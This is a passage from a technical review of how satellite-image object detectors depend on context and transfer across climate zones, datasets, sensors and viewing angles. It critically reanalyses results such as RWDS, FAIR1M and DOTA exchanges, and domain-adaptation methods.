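Mask pooling takes an extra input, a mask that marks the object pixels. In each block of 3 × 3 positions, the layer counts object and background positions and averages only the values in the larger group. For example, if five positions belong to a car and have a value of 2, and the other four belong to the road and have a value of 8, mask pooling outputs the car's 2, while max pooling outputs the road's 8.

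The team trained a ResNet-50 detector on Cityscapes with and without mask pooling. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Test images | Max pooling | Mask pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.4 | 73.6 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 56.6 | 67.0 |
| KITTI, a different street dataset | 44.7 | 59.8 |
| Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds | 43.1 | 59.8 |
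| KITTI objects on random backgrounds | 31.3 | 45.2 |

The performance drop from Cityscapes to KITTI shrank from 32 per cent to 19 per cent, and the drop for Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds shrank from 34 per cent to 19 per cent. Taken at face value, this is a large reduction in reliance on context.

But the network used correct, human-drawn masks during testing as well as training. These masks show where the objects are, which is much of what a detector has to find. That could explain why the score rose by 8 points even on ordinary Cityscapes images, where familiar context should have helped. A fairer comparison would give the same masks to a network with ordinary pooling.

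The method is also sensitive to errors in the masks. When Son and colleagues enlarged or shrank the masks enough to cause a boundary error of about 10 per cent, the Cityscapes score fell from 73.6 to between 64 and 66, about the same as with ordinary pooling. At around 20 per cent, it fell to between 49 and 54. They acknowledge that the method is circular, because someone must already have located the objects to produce the masks. Making accurate enough masks would be especially difficult for overhead images, because a mask one pixel too large on every side would cover about 50 per cent more area than a car 15 pixels long and 6 wide.

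With mask pooling, the ResNet-50 detector did worse on bicycles and motorcycles. The team suggests that some classes may depend more on context. Another possibility is that thin objects rarely fill half of a block, so the layer discards their features and keeps the background's. Small overhead objects could have the same problem.

A weakness of the causal account is that its formula treats objects and backgrounds as independent, whereas cars occur mostly on roads. A network can learn such a link in any layer that combines neighbouring features. The team's other network, EfficientNet-B0, has no early pooling layer, yet its score fell from 39.9 to 9.2 when the researchers put the Cityscapes objects on random backgrounds. Pooling therefore cannot be the only source of context reliance.

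### When context is worth keeping

Discarding context can lower accuracy if a detector will mostly work in familiar places. Shaya's radar classifiers gained about 2 points from the outer background in familiar scenes and lost 8 in new ones. With those figures, using the background improves average accuracy if fewer than about one image in five comes from a new scene. The share would differ for an overhead detector, but the calculation shows why ordinary benchmark testing, where nearly all scenes are familiar, can fail to expose a harmful shortcut.

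Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Someone counting cars across a city can accept missing the few on lawns, while someone looking for aircraft dispersed to roads cares most about the unusual cases.

A detector could use context and still show the user when context has changed the result. The detector by Ren and colleagues already predicts a class for each candidate before the tokens interact and again afterwards. If it reported both predictions, an analyst could look more closely at an object whose label changed from "plane" to "large vehicle" once the network used information from its neighbours. The comparison would show only part of the effect of context, because the features behind the first prediction already cover some surrounding ground.

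## Testing xView detectors across climate zones

Most teams that built detectors to use or limit context did not test them in regions missing from the training images. Al-Emadi and colleagues ran such a test on six standard detectors. They sorted xView's images by climate zone, trained each detector on one or two zones and tested it on the others. On tropical and temperate images, detectors trained on other zones scored roughly 35 to 55 per cent lower than detectors trained on the same zone. The gap was much smaller on dry-climate images. These tests are part of a benchmark called Real-World Distribution Shifts (RWDS), which also includes satellite images of flood and hurricane damage.

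### Sorting the images

Al-Emadi and colleagues used the coordinates supplied with every xView image to place it in the tropical, dry or temperate zone of the Köppen system, a standard climate classification. Some classes were missing from one zone or another, so the team kept only the 16 of xView's 60 classes that had at least 30 objects in every zone.

A program then divided each zone's images into training, validation and test sets. For each class in turn, it picked the remaining image with the most objects of that class. It did this three times for the training set, once for validation and once for testing, and repeated the cycle until no images were left. The training sets contained 117,265 labelled objects in the tropical zone, 43,272 in the dry zone and 124,717 in the temperate zone.

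The program allocated images one by one, so within a zone, neighbouring images of the same site can fall on both sides of the split, as in xView. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from testing on unfamiliar sites rather than from the new climate.

The team left all six detectors at their default settings. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and TOOD use a convolutional network to extract features, and DINO uses a large Swin transformer. Grounding DINO and GLIP combine a Swin transformer with a language model, so they can search an image for objects named in text.

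### What the columns mean

The paper's main results table has one column group for each zone, with an in-domain score, an out-of-domain score and the performance drop. The "tropical" group could describe detectors trained on tropical images and tested elsewhere, or detectors trained elsewhere and tested on tropical images. The supplement by Al-Emadi and colleagues makes clear which is meant, because it gives the score for every pairing of training and test zone. These are the mAP scores for Grounding DINO, out of 100 and averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

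| Trained on | Tested on tropical | Tested on dry | Tested on temperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 12.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Dry | 6.9 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| Temperate | 8.1 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| The two other zones | 8.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| All three zones | 13.5 | 13.8 | 12.9 |

The main table gives an out-of-domain score of 7.5 for the tropical zone. That is the mean of 6.9 and 8.1, the scores on tropical images of the detectors trained on dry and temperate ones. The tropical-trained detector averaged 7.9 in the other two zones, so the columns must name the test zone. The drop is then

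100 × (12.9 − 7.5) / 12.9 = 42 per cent.

The calculation compares detectors with different training sets on the same test images, so the drop cannot be due to harder images in the new zone.

Dry images have the smallest drops as a test zone, at 7 to 25 per cent across the six detectors, but most of the detectors transfer worst when trained on dry images. Dry-trained detectors lose 36 to 55 per cent when tested in other zones, compared with 34 to 41 per cent for tropical training and 14 to 34 per cent for temperate training. Confusing test zones with training zones when reading the columns would make dry-trained detectors appear to transfer best.

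### Training on one zone or two

The next table gives the published drop, in per cent, for each test zone after training on one of the other two zones (averaged across the two) and after training on both.

| Detector | Tropical, one | Tropical, both | Dry, one | Dry, both | Temperate, one | Temperate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 47 | 36 | 20 | 13 | 56 | 47 |
| Mask R-CNN | 49 | 37 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 46 |
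| TOOD | 49 | 39 | 22 | 19 | 52 | 42 |
| DINO | 49 | 38 | 17 | 16 | 49 | 40 |
| Grounding DINO | 42 | 33 | 7 | 12 | 46 | 29 |
| GLIP | 36 | 24 | 7 | 6 | 41 | 31 |

Training on two zones reduced the drop in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The drop was then 24–39 per cent on tropical images, 6–19 per cent on dry images and 29–47 per cent on temperate images. The exception was Grounding DINO on dry images, where the drop rose from 7 to 12 per cent. Its out-of-domain score improved from 10.0 to 11.0, but its in-domain score improved more, from 10.8 to 12.5, because the in-domain detectors were now trained on images from another zone as well as dry images.

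Part of the apparent benefit of training on two zones comes from comparing it with the average of a good and a bad single zone. For someone who already has images from the better zone, the useful comparison is with that zone alone. By that comparison, training on two zones still scored higher for all six detectors on tropical and temperate images. Grounding DINO's score on temperate images, for example, rose from 7.2 with tropical training to 9.3 when the team added dry images. On dry images, the advantage mostly disappeared. Three detectors scored higher than with temperate training alone, GLIP scored the same, and TOOD and Grounding DINO scored slightly lower.

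Al-Emadi and colleagues conclude that training on several climate zones helps detectors generalise. It does seem to help, but adding the dry images to the tropical ones also increased the number of training objects by 37 per cent. To show that variety itself matters, they would have needed to compare training on one zone with training on two, using the same number of objects of each class.

### What the grid says about causes

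A shortage of labels explains much of the odd result for dry images. The dry training set is little more than a third the size of the others, so the detectors trained on it are a weak baseline for judging detectors trained in other zones. On dry images, Grounding DINO scored 11.4 when trained on temperate images and 10.8 when trained on dry ones, while GLIP scored 9.2 and 8.8. Training Grounding DINO on all three zones raised its score on dry images by 3.0 points but changed its scores on tropical and temperate images by less than a point. When detectors trained on all three zones are the baseline, the drops on dry images are 23 to 36 per cent instead of 7 to 25.

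The total number of labels cannot explain the losses between the tropical and temperate zones, whose training sets differ in size by only 6 per cent. On temperate images, tropical-trained detectors scored 38 to 55 per cent lower than temperate-trained ones. On tropical images, temperate-trained detectors scored 32 to 48 per cent lower than tropical-trained ones. The number of labels per class may still differ a good deal between the zones, which could affect the scores because mAP weights rare and common classes equally.

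The cleanest comparison is between tropical-trained and temperate-trained detectors tested on the same dry-zone images. The two training sets had similar numbers of labels and included few if any of the test sites. All six detectors scored higher when trained on temperate images, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Temperate images must therefore be more useful than tropical ones for training detectors to work in the dry zone, though this could be because of the ground, the light, the buildings, the vehicles or the mix of classes.

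RWDS provides good evidence that xView detectors do worse in new climate zones, but very little evidence about how much of the loss comes from context. For example, a metal roof among palm trees and a tiled roof among hedges differ in both object and background, and the two images probably differ in light and haze as well. A detector that misses the second house may have relied on the palms, or its training data may have included too few tiled roofs. Pasting the same houses onto tropical and temperate ground would help separate these explanations, but RWDS includes no such test.

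The low absolute scores also make the smaller differences harder to interpret. The best single-zone result is 13.1, or 28.1 at an IoU of 0.5. Such low scores are normal for xView. *Geography-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) reports between 10.8 and 17.7 at an IoU of 0.5 for an older detector, RetinaNet, with different kinds of pre-training. But with 16 classes, a 16-point change in one class's AP moves the mean by one point, and a class near the minimum of 30 objects could have only a handful in the test set. Al-Emadi and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so the 0.6-point advantage of temperate training on dry images could be due to chance. The large drops on tropical and temperate images are much less likely to be due to chance, because they appear in all six detectors.

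### Wrong names, false alarms and missed objects

Al-Emadi and colleagues also looked at the kinds of mistakes the detectors made. They used a toolbox that Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) presented in *TIDE*. It sorts errors into six types, which *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes as follows:

- Classification: the box is well placed but has the wrong class.
- Localisation: the class is right but the box is badly placed.
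- Both: the class is wrong and the box is badly placed.
- Duplicate: the box marks an object that a more confident box has already claimed.
- Background: the box does not overlap any object of the target classes.
- Missed: the detector fails to find an object, and none of the class or placement errors above accounts for it.

The team applied the toolbox to detectors trained on tropical images and tested on dry ones. Classification errors were the largest cause of lost score. The second largest was background errors for Grounding DINO and GLIP, and missed objects for Faster R-CNN.

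A detector that relies on an object's surroundings should often miss objects and raise false alarms, as in the earlier example of aircraft dispersed from an airfield to roads. It can also misclassify objects, as when it mistakes a lorry beside a quay for a barge. But it could make the same mistake simply because the local lorries are unfamiliar, so the type of error is not enough to determine whether context caused it.

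Classification errors were also prominent when Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO were both trained and tested in the dry zone. xView has many similar classes, so some of the classification errors in the new zone probably have nothing to do with climate. The names of the error types can also mislead. *What's in the Black Box?* found that most of what the toolbox counts as localisation errors began in the part of the detector that assigns classes. The analysis also covers only one pair of zones, in which Grounding DINO lost 20 per cent. The larger losses on temperate images may involve a different mix of errors.

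### Flooded buildings in India and the United States

The other RWDS tests use xBD, a collection of satellite images of disasters. The team turned xBD's building outlines into boxes and merged its four damage grades into two classes, damaged and undamaged. One test compares floods in India with floods in the United States.

When tested on US images, detectors trained on Indian images scored 61 to 93 per cent lower than those trained on US ones. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 25.5 to 1.8 and Grounding DINO's from 31.3 to 10.8. When tested on Indian images, detectors trained on US images scored 51 to 72 per cent lower than those trained on Indian ones.

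The Indian images were hard for every detector. Grounding DINO scored 31.3 in the US and 3.3 in India when trained on US images, and only 6.7 in India when trained on Indian images. Most of the 28-point difference would therefore remain even with local training data, because it comes from the images themselves. Grounding DINO trained on both countries scored 31.2 in the US and 6.9 in India, so a single detector can learn both places about as well as two separate ones.

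Much of the drop in score on US images involves inaccurately placed boxes. At an IoU of 0.5, Grounding DINO's score fell by 54 per cent, from 67.7 to 31.3. At 0.75, it fell by 80 per cent, from 25.8 to 5.1. The detector, trained on Indian images, still found many American buildings but drew imprecise boxes around them. Differences in the size, shape and spacing of houses could easily cause this, and are a more obvious explanation than a learned link between buildings and their surroundings.

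### Hurricanes closer together

The third set of tests covers four hurricanes that Al-Emadi and colleagues group as North American. Performance fell by 53 to 86 per cent after training on a single hurricane. Detectors should have done better within one part of the world if distance were the main problem. The table gives Grounding DINO's mAP and the share of damaged buildings in each training set, calculated from the published counts.

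| Trained on | Damaged share | Florence | Michael | Harvey | Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 21% | 39.3 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Michael | 35% | 18.2 | 24.2 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| Harvey | 50% | 23.7 | 9.4 | 31.0 | 1.0 |
| Matthew | 82% | 10.4 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| The other three | – | 28.2 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |

The results for Matthew are poor throughout, and the team suspects label errors and too few examples of one class. Even with Matthew set aside, distance alone does not determine how badly a detector transfers. Grounding DINO's losses ran from 40 to 74 per cent between Florence, Michael and Harvey, which all struck the US mainland, and were 51 and 65 per cent between India and the US.

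The nature of the damage may matter more. RWGAI's *Introducing RWDS*, the research group's announcement of the benchmark, describes the hurricane set as a test of different damage patterns, intensity and infrastructure rather than geography. The table also shows that the prior odds of damage differ greatly between storms. Matthew has four damaged buildings for every undamaged one, while Florence has the opposite ratio, and a detector trained on either storm may carry that ratio into its predictions for the next. Context could also be legitimate evidence here. A flooded house often has an intact roof, so the water around it may be the best evidence of damage. A detector that learned this cue from one storm would gain little from it after a storm in which wind tore off the roofs.

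Label counts again account for some of the asymmetry. Harvey has 18,493 training buildings and Florence has 5,298, and the detector trained on Harvey did much better on Florence than the one trained on Florence did on Harvey. Training on more storms usually helped, but not always. GLIP's score on Florence rose from 26.3 with the best single hurricane to 30.7 with three. On Harvey, Grounding DINO did slightly worse after training on the other three storms than after training on Michael alone.

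### Holding out whole areas

Later studies have used stricter geographic splits, though mostly for other tasks. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) uses aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and of Utah, and reserves one of nine Selwyn areas and one of seven Utah areas for testing. On the Utah test area, all four detectors had an AP at least 25.7 per cent higher after training in Utah than after training in Selwyn. Familiarity with the test site cannot explain this gap, because the Utah training data excluded that area. The car classifier trained on the COWC photographs had transferred to Utah much better, but it was trained on five places instead of one and only classified patches centred on a candidate.

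Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-scale Climate-Aware Satellite Image Dataset for Domain Adaptive Land-Cover Semantic Segmentation*, reserved two whole regions for testing in each of four Asian climate zones. Their models labelled every pixel as building, road, forest, water or background, rather than drawing boxes. The score is the IoU between predicted and true areas, averaged over the five classes. Scores ranged from 39.9 to 60.9 out of 100 within a zone, but fell to between 8.5 and 15.3 across zones.

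These models had nearly stopped working, since labelling every pixel "forest" would score 12 on land that is 60 per cent forest. Models transferred between the two tropical zones scored 9.1 and 12.8, little better than the 8.5 and 12.2 for those transferred between the temperate zone and the rainforest. Climate therefore does not fully explain the low scores, and differences in image processing may have contributed. Liu and colleagues found that the zones also differ in texture, pixel values, object shapes and class mix, so the causes are as hard to separate as they are in RWDS.

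Some detectors transfer well. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) describes a detector of field boundaries trained on nine European countries and tested on image patches from 100 countries. At an IoU of 0.5, it performed almost as well in North America (mAP 0.317) and Latin America (0.314) as in Europe (0.332), but it scored only 0.251 in Africa and 0.161 in Asia and Oceania. The researchers attribute the lower scores to small, fragmented fields with faint edges rather than to the regions' absence from training. That is plausible, but they would need to train detectors on African and Asian images to show how much local data could improve the scores.

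More elaborate training methods have not solved the problem so far. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, tested methods designed to help classifiers in unseen regions and found them all similarly weak. Ordinary training combined with CLIP gave better results than recent specialised methods. Similarly, among the detectors in RWDS, Grounding DINO and GLIP, which had also learned from text, usually had the smallest drops in performance. On tropical images, GLIP scored lower than DINO in-domain (9.8 against 11.0) but higher out-of-domain (6.3 against 5.6). Both use the large Swin transformer, so a larger image network cannot explain GLIP's advantage, though the two detectors differ in more than their use of text.

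*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a review, still calls transfer to new regions a major challenge and notes that much of the literature studies a single disaster in a single region. It recommends putting distinct regions in the training, validation and test sets, so that no combination of region and disaster appears in more than one. If the sites within each RWDS climate zone were split the same way, detectors could no longer gain in-domain accuracy from having seen the same airports and car parks in training. Al-Emadi and colleagues have released the data needed for this, but according to their code page, detailed training and evaluation instructions are still to come.

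## Moving a detector to another dataset or sensor

The climate-zone tests ran detectors on images of new places but kept xView's satellite and labelling rules. Moving a detector to another dataset can change the places, sensor, image processing and labels at once. Scores usually fall, but comparing the wrong pair of scores can make the fall look much larger or smaller than it is.

### Exchanges between DOTA and two other datasets

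FAIR1M contains more than 15,000 images from Google Earth and the Chinese Gaofen satellites, with about a million labelled objects and a GSD of 0.3 to 0.8 m. In *FAIR1M*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one RoI Transformer on this dataset and another on DOTA, then tested each on both. They compared only three broad classes, because DOTA lacks FAIR1M's 37 detailed ones. The table gives AP out of 100.

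| Tested on | Trained on | Aircraft | Ships | Vehicles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | DOTA | 90.3 | 81.3 | 71.9 | 81.2 |
| DOTA | FAIR1M | 81.5 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| FAIR1M | FAIR1M | 90.7 | 39.1 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| FAIR1M | DOTA | 81.0 | 33.7 | 45.1 | 53.2 |

On DOTA images, a detector trained on another dataset had a mean score 17 per cent lower than one trained on DOTA. On FAIR1M images, the corresponding difference was 12 per cent.

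Sun and colleagues read the results differently, comparing each detector's scores across the two test sets. The DOTA-trained detector scored 27.9 points lower on FAIR1M than on DOTA, while the FAIR1M-trained detector scored 6.8 points higher on DOTA than on FAIR1M. They conclude that FAIR1M covers DOTA's characteristics and adds others. But FAIR1M is a harder test for both detectors, since even the one trained on it scored 20.6 points lower there than the DOTA-trained detector did on DOTA. When the two are compared on the same test images, the DOTA-trained detector trailed by about 7 points on FAIR1M, and the FAIR1M-trained detector trailed by about 14 on DOTA.

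Xia and colleagues ran an earlier exchange between DOTA and UCAS-AOD, a smaller dataset of planes and vehicles, using the detector YOLOv2.

| Tested on | Trained on | Planes | Small vehicles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCAS-AOD | UCAS-AOD | 90.7 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| UCAS-AOD | DOTA | 87.2 | 65.1 | 76.2 |
| DOTA | DOTA | 74.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 |
| DOTA | UCAS-AOD | 62.9 | 44.2 | 53.6 |

They too compared each detector's scores across the test sets, and concluded that DOTA covers most of the patterns in UCAS-AOD and has others of its own. But the UCAS-trained detector scored within 7 points of the DOTA-trained one on DOTA, while the DOTA-trained detector scored 13 points below the UCAS-trained one on UCAS-AOD. The scores on DOTA were low mostly because its images were hard for YOLOv2, whichever dataset it was trained on.

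### A visitor that beat the home detector

Li, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Holistically Detect Bridges from Large-Size VHR Remote Sensing Imagery*, report a case in which a detector trained on another dataset did better than one trained on the dataset being tested. They built GLH-Bridge, a set of 6,000 images with 59,737 bridges, and trained the detector Oriented R-CNN separately on it, on the bridge images in DOTA 1.0 and on those in DIOR-R. The paper's table lists the training sets across the top, so reading its rows as training sets would reverse the result. The table in this report lists them down the side.

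| Trained on | Tested on GLH-Bridge | Tested on DOTA | Tested on DIOR-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLH-Bridge | 34.2 | 49.6 | 20.7 |
| DOTA | 15.8 | 45.8 | 12.1 |
| DIOR-R | 15.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 |

The detector trained on GLH-Bridge scored 3.8 points higher on DOTA and 0.9 points higher on DIOR-R than the detectors trained on those datasets. But the detector trained on DOTA scored 54 per cent lower on GLH-Bridge than the one trained on GLH-Bridge.

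The detector trained on DOTA itself was probably a weak baseline, since it had only 288 training images, all containing bridges. In another of the team's DOTA tests, which appears to have used all the classes, Oriented R-CNN scored 54.5 on bridges. If the team measured overlap the same way in both tests, that is better than the transferred detector's 49.6. Training on images without bridges may have helped Oriented R-CNN learn not to mistake roads and quays for bridges.

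Li and colleagues argue that earlier bridge detectors gave too much weight to water, and their dataset, GLH-Bridge, also includes bridges over dry riverbeds, valleys, vegetation and roads. A detector that relies on water should miss many of these, which would fit the poor result of the DOTA-trained detector. But GLH-Bridge has more than ten times as many training bridges as DOTA, which alone could explain much of the difference. Training detectors on equal numbers of bridges from each dataset, and scoring bridges over water and over dry ground separately, would help distinguish the two causes.

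### When the labels disagree

Some of the performance loss in these exchanges may come from differences in labeling rather than in the images. Datasets differ in which objects they label and what they call them, and a detector learns these conventions along with the appearance of the objects.

Datasets differ in the smallest objects they label. Sun and colleagues left objects shorter than 16 pixels out of FAIR1M, so at a GSD of 0.8 m a ship under about 13 m has no box. If a detector trained on another dataset correctly finds such a boat, the detection counts as a false alarm. A detector trained on FAIR1M has learned to ignore small boats and will miss them wherever another dataset labels them. Suppose 30 of 100 labelled ships in a new test set are below the old size limit, and the detector misses those but finds 90 per cent of the rest. It then finds only 63 ships, although it is no worse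 at recognising the ships it was trained to report.

The datasets also define classes differently, with DOTA dividing vehicles into small and large and UCAS-AOD using a single vehicle class. If a DOTA-trained detector labels a van in UCAS-AOD as a large vehicle, and the evaluation counts only small-vehicle predictions, the van is scored as missed. This could explain part of the drop in the vehicle score from 88.2 to 65.1.

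Labelling and context are especially hard to separate for bridges. Li and colleagues label bridges that cross roads, but leave out strongly curved roads over water. A detector trained on a dataset that labels only river bridges would ignore bridges over roads because they were unlabelled in its training data. Ignoring them would be correct under that dataset's rules, so the detector's reliance on water would partly reflect how the dataset defines a bridge.

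A few checks can separate label mismatch from visual change. Researchers can merge classes until each class name covers the same kinds of objects in both datasets, as Sun and colleagues did, and exclude objects below the larger of the two datasets' minimum object sizes. They can also score the boxes while ignoring class to see whether the detector found the objects but labeled them differently. The most direct check is to have people relabel a sample of the test images under the training dataset's rules, then score the same predictions against both sets of labels. The images and the detector stay the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from the labels.

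### Why aircraft sometimes travel well

In the FAIR1M exchange, aircraft scores fell by only 10 or 11 per cent, compared with 13 to 18 per cent for vehicles and 14 to 24 per cent for ships. One possible reason is that airliners have a long body and two wings, and the same models fly in every country, while fishing boats and lorries vary more from place to place. Nearly all the named aircraft types in FAIR1M are made by Boeing, Airbus or the Chinese manufacturer COMAC.

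Most large civil airports also look alike, with pale concrete, painted lines and a nearby terminal, so a detector that relied on these features would lose little accuracy in a test of this kind. FAIR1M's aircraft come from 34 airports, and both datasets draw on Google Earth, so they may share some airports or even some images.

Aircraft do not always transfer as well as they did in the FAIR1M exchange. Training on UCAS-AOD instead of DOTA lowered the plane score on DOTA by 16 per cent and the small-vehicle score by only 4 per cent. Han, Wang and Chen (2025), in *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, tested an xView-trained detector on DOTA without adjusting it. Its AP for planes was 63.5, which was 33 per cent below that of a detector that had also trained on all of DOTA's training images. The gap was 23 per cent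 for ships and 57 per cent for storage tanks.

When detection of aircraft transfers well, it is unclear whether the aircraft's shape or the surrounding airfield matters more, because nearly all the aircraft in the data appear in typical airfield settings. Separate scores for aircraft on grass, in desert storage yards or in flight would help, but only a transplant test would change the background while keeping the aircraft the same.

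### Finer and coarser images

A change in GSD affects both an object's size in pixels and the amount of ground in each chip. An 800-pixel chip covers 240 m of ground at 0.3 m per pixel and 640 m at 0.8 m, which is about seven times the area. A 4.5 m car shrinks from 15 pixels to fewer than 6, so the detector has less information about the car and more about its surroundings. If the GSD is known, enlarging the image can restore the car's length in pixels but not the lost detail.

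Biswas and Tešić (2024), in *Domain Adaptation with Contrastive Learning for Object Detection in Satellite Imagery*, trained the detector CenterNet2 on DIOR, whose GSD ranges from 0.5 to 30 m, and tested it on the ten classes that DIOR shares with DOTA 2.0. It scored 8.9 on vehicles, 78 per cent below the 40.4 of a detector trained on DOTA. On tennis courts it scored 74.2, 21 per cent below the DOTA-trained detector's 93.5. GSD is a plausible reason for the larger drop on vehicles. A 4.5 m car is at most 9 pixels long in DIOR but can be 45 pixels long in DOTA, while a tennis court is large enough to recognise at many scales.

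But performance on bridges fell by 77 per cent, and many bridges are much larger than cars. The labels, regions and backgrounds also changed, so the test cannot isolate the effect of GSD. Van Etten's car experiment isolated it, but used a new detector for each GSD. Its results show how much information remains in coarser images, and a single detector used at every GSD would probably do worse.

### Looking from the side

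A satellite can tilt to photograph a place it does not pass directly over. Tall objects then appear to lean away from the satellite. The top of an object shifts by the object's height times the tangent of the angle from vertical, so at 30 degrees the tip of an airliner's 12 m tail moves 6.9 m. At 0.3 m per pixel that is 23 pixels, enough to change the aircraft's outline. At 10 degrees the shift is 7 pixels.

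The context changes as well. At 30 degrees off nadir, a terminal 30 m high hides a strip of apron about 17 m wide on its far side, along with any small vehicles there, and one of its walls comes into view. Each pixel also covers more ground. On flat land, a GSD of 0.3 m at nadir becomes roughly 0.35 m in one direction and 0.40 m in the other.

Tilt can even create a label mismatch if one dataset boxes the roofs of buildings and another boxes their bases. For a building 30 m high and 20 m wide that appears to lean directly along its width, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.58 at 10 degrees of tilt but only 0.07 at 30. A detector trained on roofs could find every roof perfectly and still fail a test that uses boxes around the bases.

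These figures describe the geometry. To measure how much performance a detector actually loses, researchers need images of the same objects from several angles in similar light. Repeated images of one place also help in other tests because they hold much of the context constant. FAIR1M includes some, and Sun and colleagues show detections at Gaoqi airport in 2015 and 2016 and at Dalian port in 2016 and 2017. They report that their detector coped with the different light, but they give no separate scores for each date.

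### Colour, brightness and image processing

Removing colour takes away cues from both the object and its surroundings. A red lorry may look the same as a grey one, and grass may look like tarmac. Li and colleagues show that their detector still found bridges in some of DOTA's greyscale images, but they do not score those images separately.

Bit depth determines how many brightness levels an image can hold. Many satellite sensors record 11 bits, or 2,048 levels, while ordinary image files have 8 bits, or 256. If a program divides the full range into 256 equal steps, each step covers eight of the original levels. A grey aircraft that differs from the concrete apron by six levels may get the same value as the apron. Stretching the brightness range present in the scene before the conversion would preserve more of the difference.

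Such adjustments make an object's pixel values depend on its context. Histogram equalisation, for example, spreads pixel values according to their rank within the image. An aircraft brighter than 60 per cent of the pixels in its scene gets a value of about 153 out of 255. In a snowy scene, where it is brighter than only 20 per cent of the pixels, the same aircraft gets about 51. Sun and colleagues used histogram equalisation on the hue of the Gaofen images, so an object's colour in these images can depend partly on its surroundings, and the object keeps that colour when someone pastes it into another processed image.

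Biswas and Tešić provide a rough measure of how much image style matters. They used CycleGAN, a network that redraws images from one collection in the style of another, to make DOTA-like copies of the DIOR images. The copies kept the original boxes, so the detector could train on them without DOTA labels. This raised its score on DOTA from 35.2 to 37.4, about a twelfth of the way to the 61.2 scored by a detector trained on DOTA labels. CycleGAN had trained for only two passes through the data, and better copies might help more. The redrawing can also change the texture of objects, so the gain can't be attributed to colour alone.

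### Teaching a network to ignore style

The redrawn images were the first part of a longer method of domain adaptation. Biswas and Tešić wanted the network to produce similar features for a scene in either style, using labels from DIOR but only unlabelled images from DOTA. The full method has four steps:

1. CycleGAN makes a DOTA-like copy of each DIOR image and a DIOR-like copy of each DOTA image.
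2. The detector's network processes the originals and the copies. The method takes features from an early layer, which capture colour and texture, and from a late one, which are more abstract.
3. A contrastive loss pulls the features of an image towards those of its copy, and pushes them away from the features of seven other images.
4. The detector learns to draw boxes from the labelled DIOR images and their DOTA-like copies.

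For each image, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log [exp(s / τ) / Σ exp(sₙ / τ)]

Here s is the similarity between the image and its copy, sₙ is its similarity to each of the seven others, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.12 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.6 to each of the others, the loss is −0.55. If the new style lowers the similarity to the copy to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.95, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

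The table shows the scores on DOTA 2.0 as the researchers added each part.

| Detector | mAP |
|---|---|
| CenterNet2 trained on DIOR | 32.1 |
| With a different feature extractor and training loss | 35.2 |
| With DOTA-like copies as well | 37.4 |
| With contrastive losses at both layers as well | 46.7 |
| CenterNet2 trained on DOTA labels | 61.2 |

The complete method closed half of the original gap, leaving 14.5 points. The first 3.1 points of the gain came from a better detector and needed no DOTA images. The comparison with the last row also favors the method, because the DOTA-trained detector lacked the improved design and might have scored higher with it.

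Biswas and Tešić chose the number of comparison images and the value of τ after seeing how each affected scores on DOTA. Someone with no labels from the new source could not choose them this way, and a poor choice of τ lowered the score considerably. They also trained the full method for twice as long as the baseline, though they report that further training brought little benefit.

The method leaves the network free to use context. An image and its copy show the same ground, so the network can minimize the contrastive loss and still associate aircraft with aprons. It learns to ignore the look of the imagery, which should help with a new sensor but does little to help it detect aircraft on an unfamiliar kind of ground. Some classes that earlier researchers considered dependent on context also remained far behind the DOTA-trained detector. The score for bridges, for example, rose from 10.5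 to 24.5, compared with 46.2 for that detector.

### From xView to DOTA without the xView images

The contrastive method needs images from the original dataset during adaptation. An organisation may receive a trained detector without them because the images are secret or the files are too large to send. Han and colleagues studied this source-free case by moving a DINO detector from xView to DOTA 1.0. They used three shared classes and merged xView's subclasses to match DOTA's classes.

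Their starting point was self-training with two copies of the xView-trained detector, called the teacher and the student. The teacher sees a lightly altered DOTA image and predicts boxes. The student sees a heavily altered version of the same image and learns to reproduce those boxes. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

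Teacher-student training can go wrong because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and passes them back. In the experiments, the score rose in the first few rounds of training and then collapsed. A user without labels would have had no good way to know when to stop.

Han and colleagues therefore added a small number of labelled DOTA images. They also used DINOv2, a general image model trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, to check the teacher's less confident boxes. They used the labelled images to calculate four typical DINOv2 descriptions of each class and of the background. They kept a less confident box only if its DINOv2 description was similar enough to one of these and the best match belonged to the class the teacher had predicted. They also trained the detector to make its features more like DINOv2's. The results are on DOTA's validation images, at an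 IoU of 0.5.

| Training after xView | Planes | Storage tanks | Ships | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 33.2 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| Unlabelled DOTA images only | 72.7 | 48.9 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| 1% of DOTA labels only | 69.6 | 60.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| 5% of DOTA labels only | 81.9 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 70.5 |
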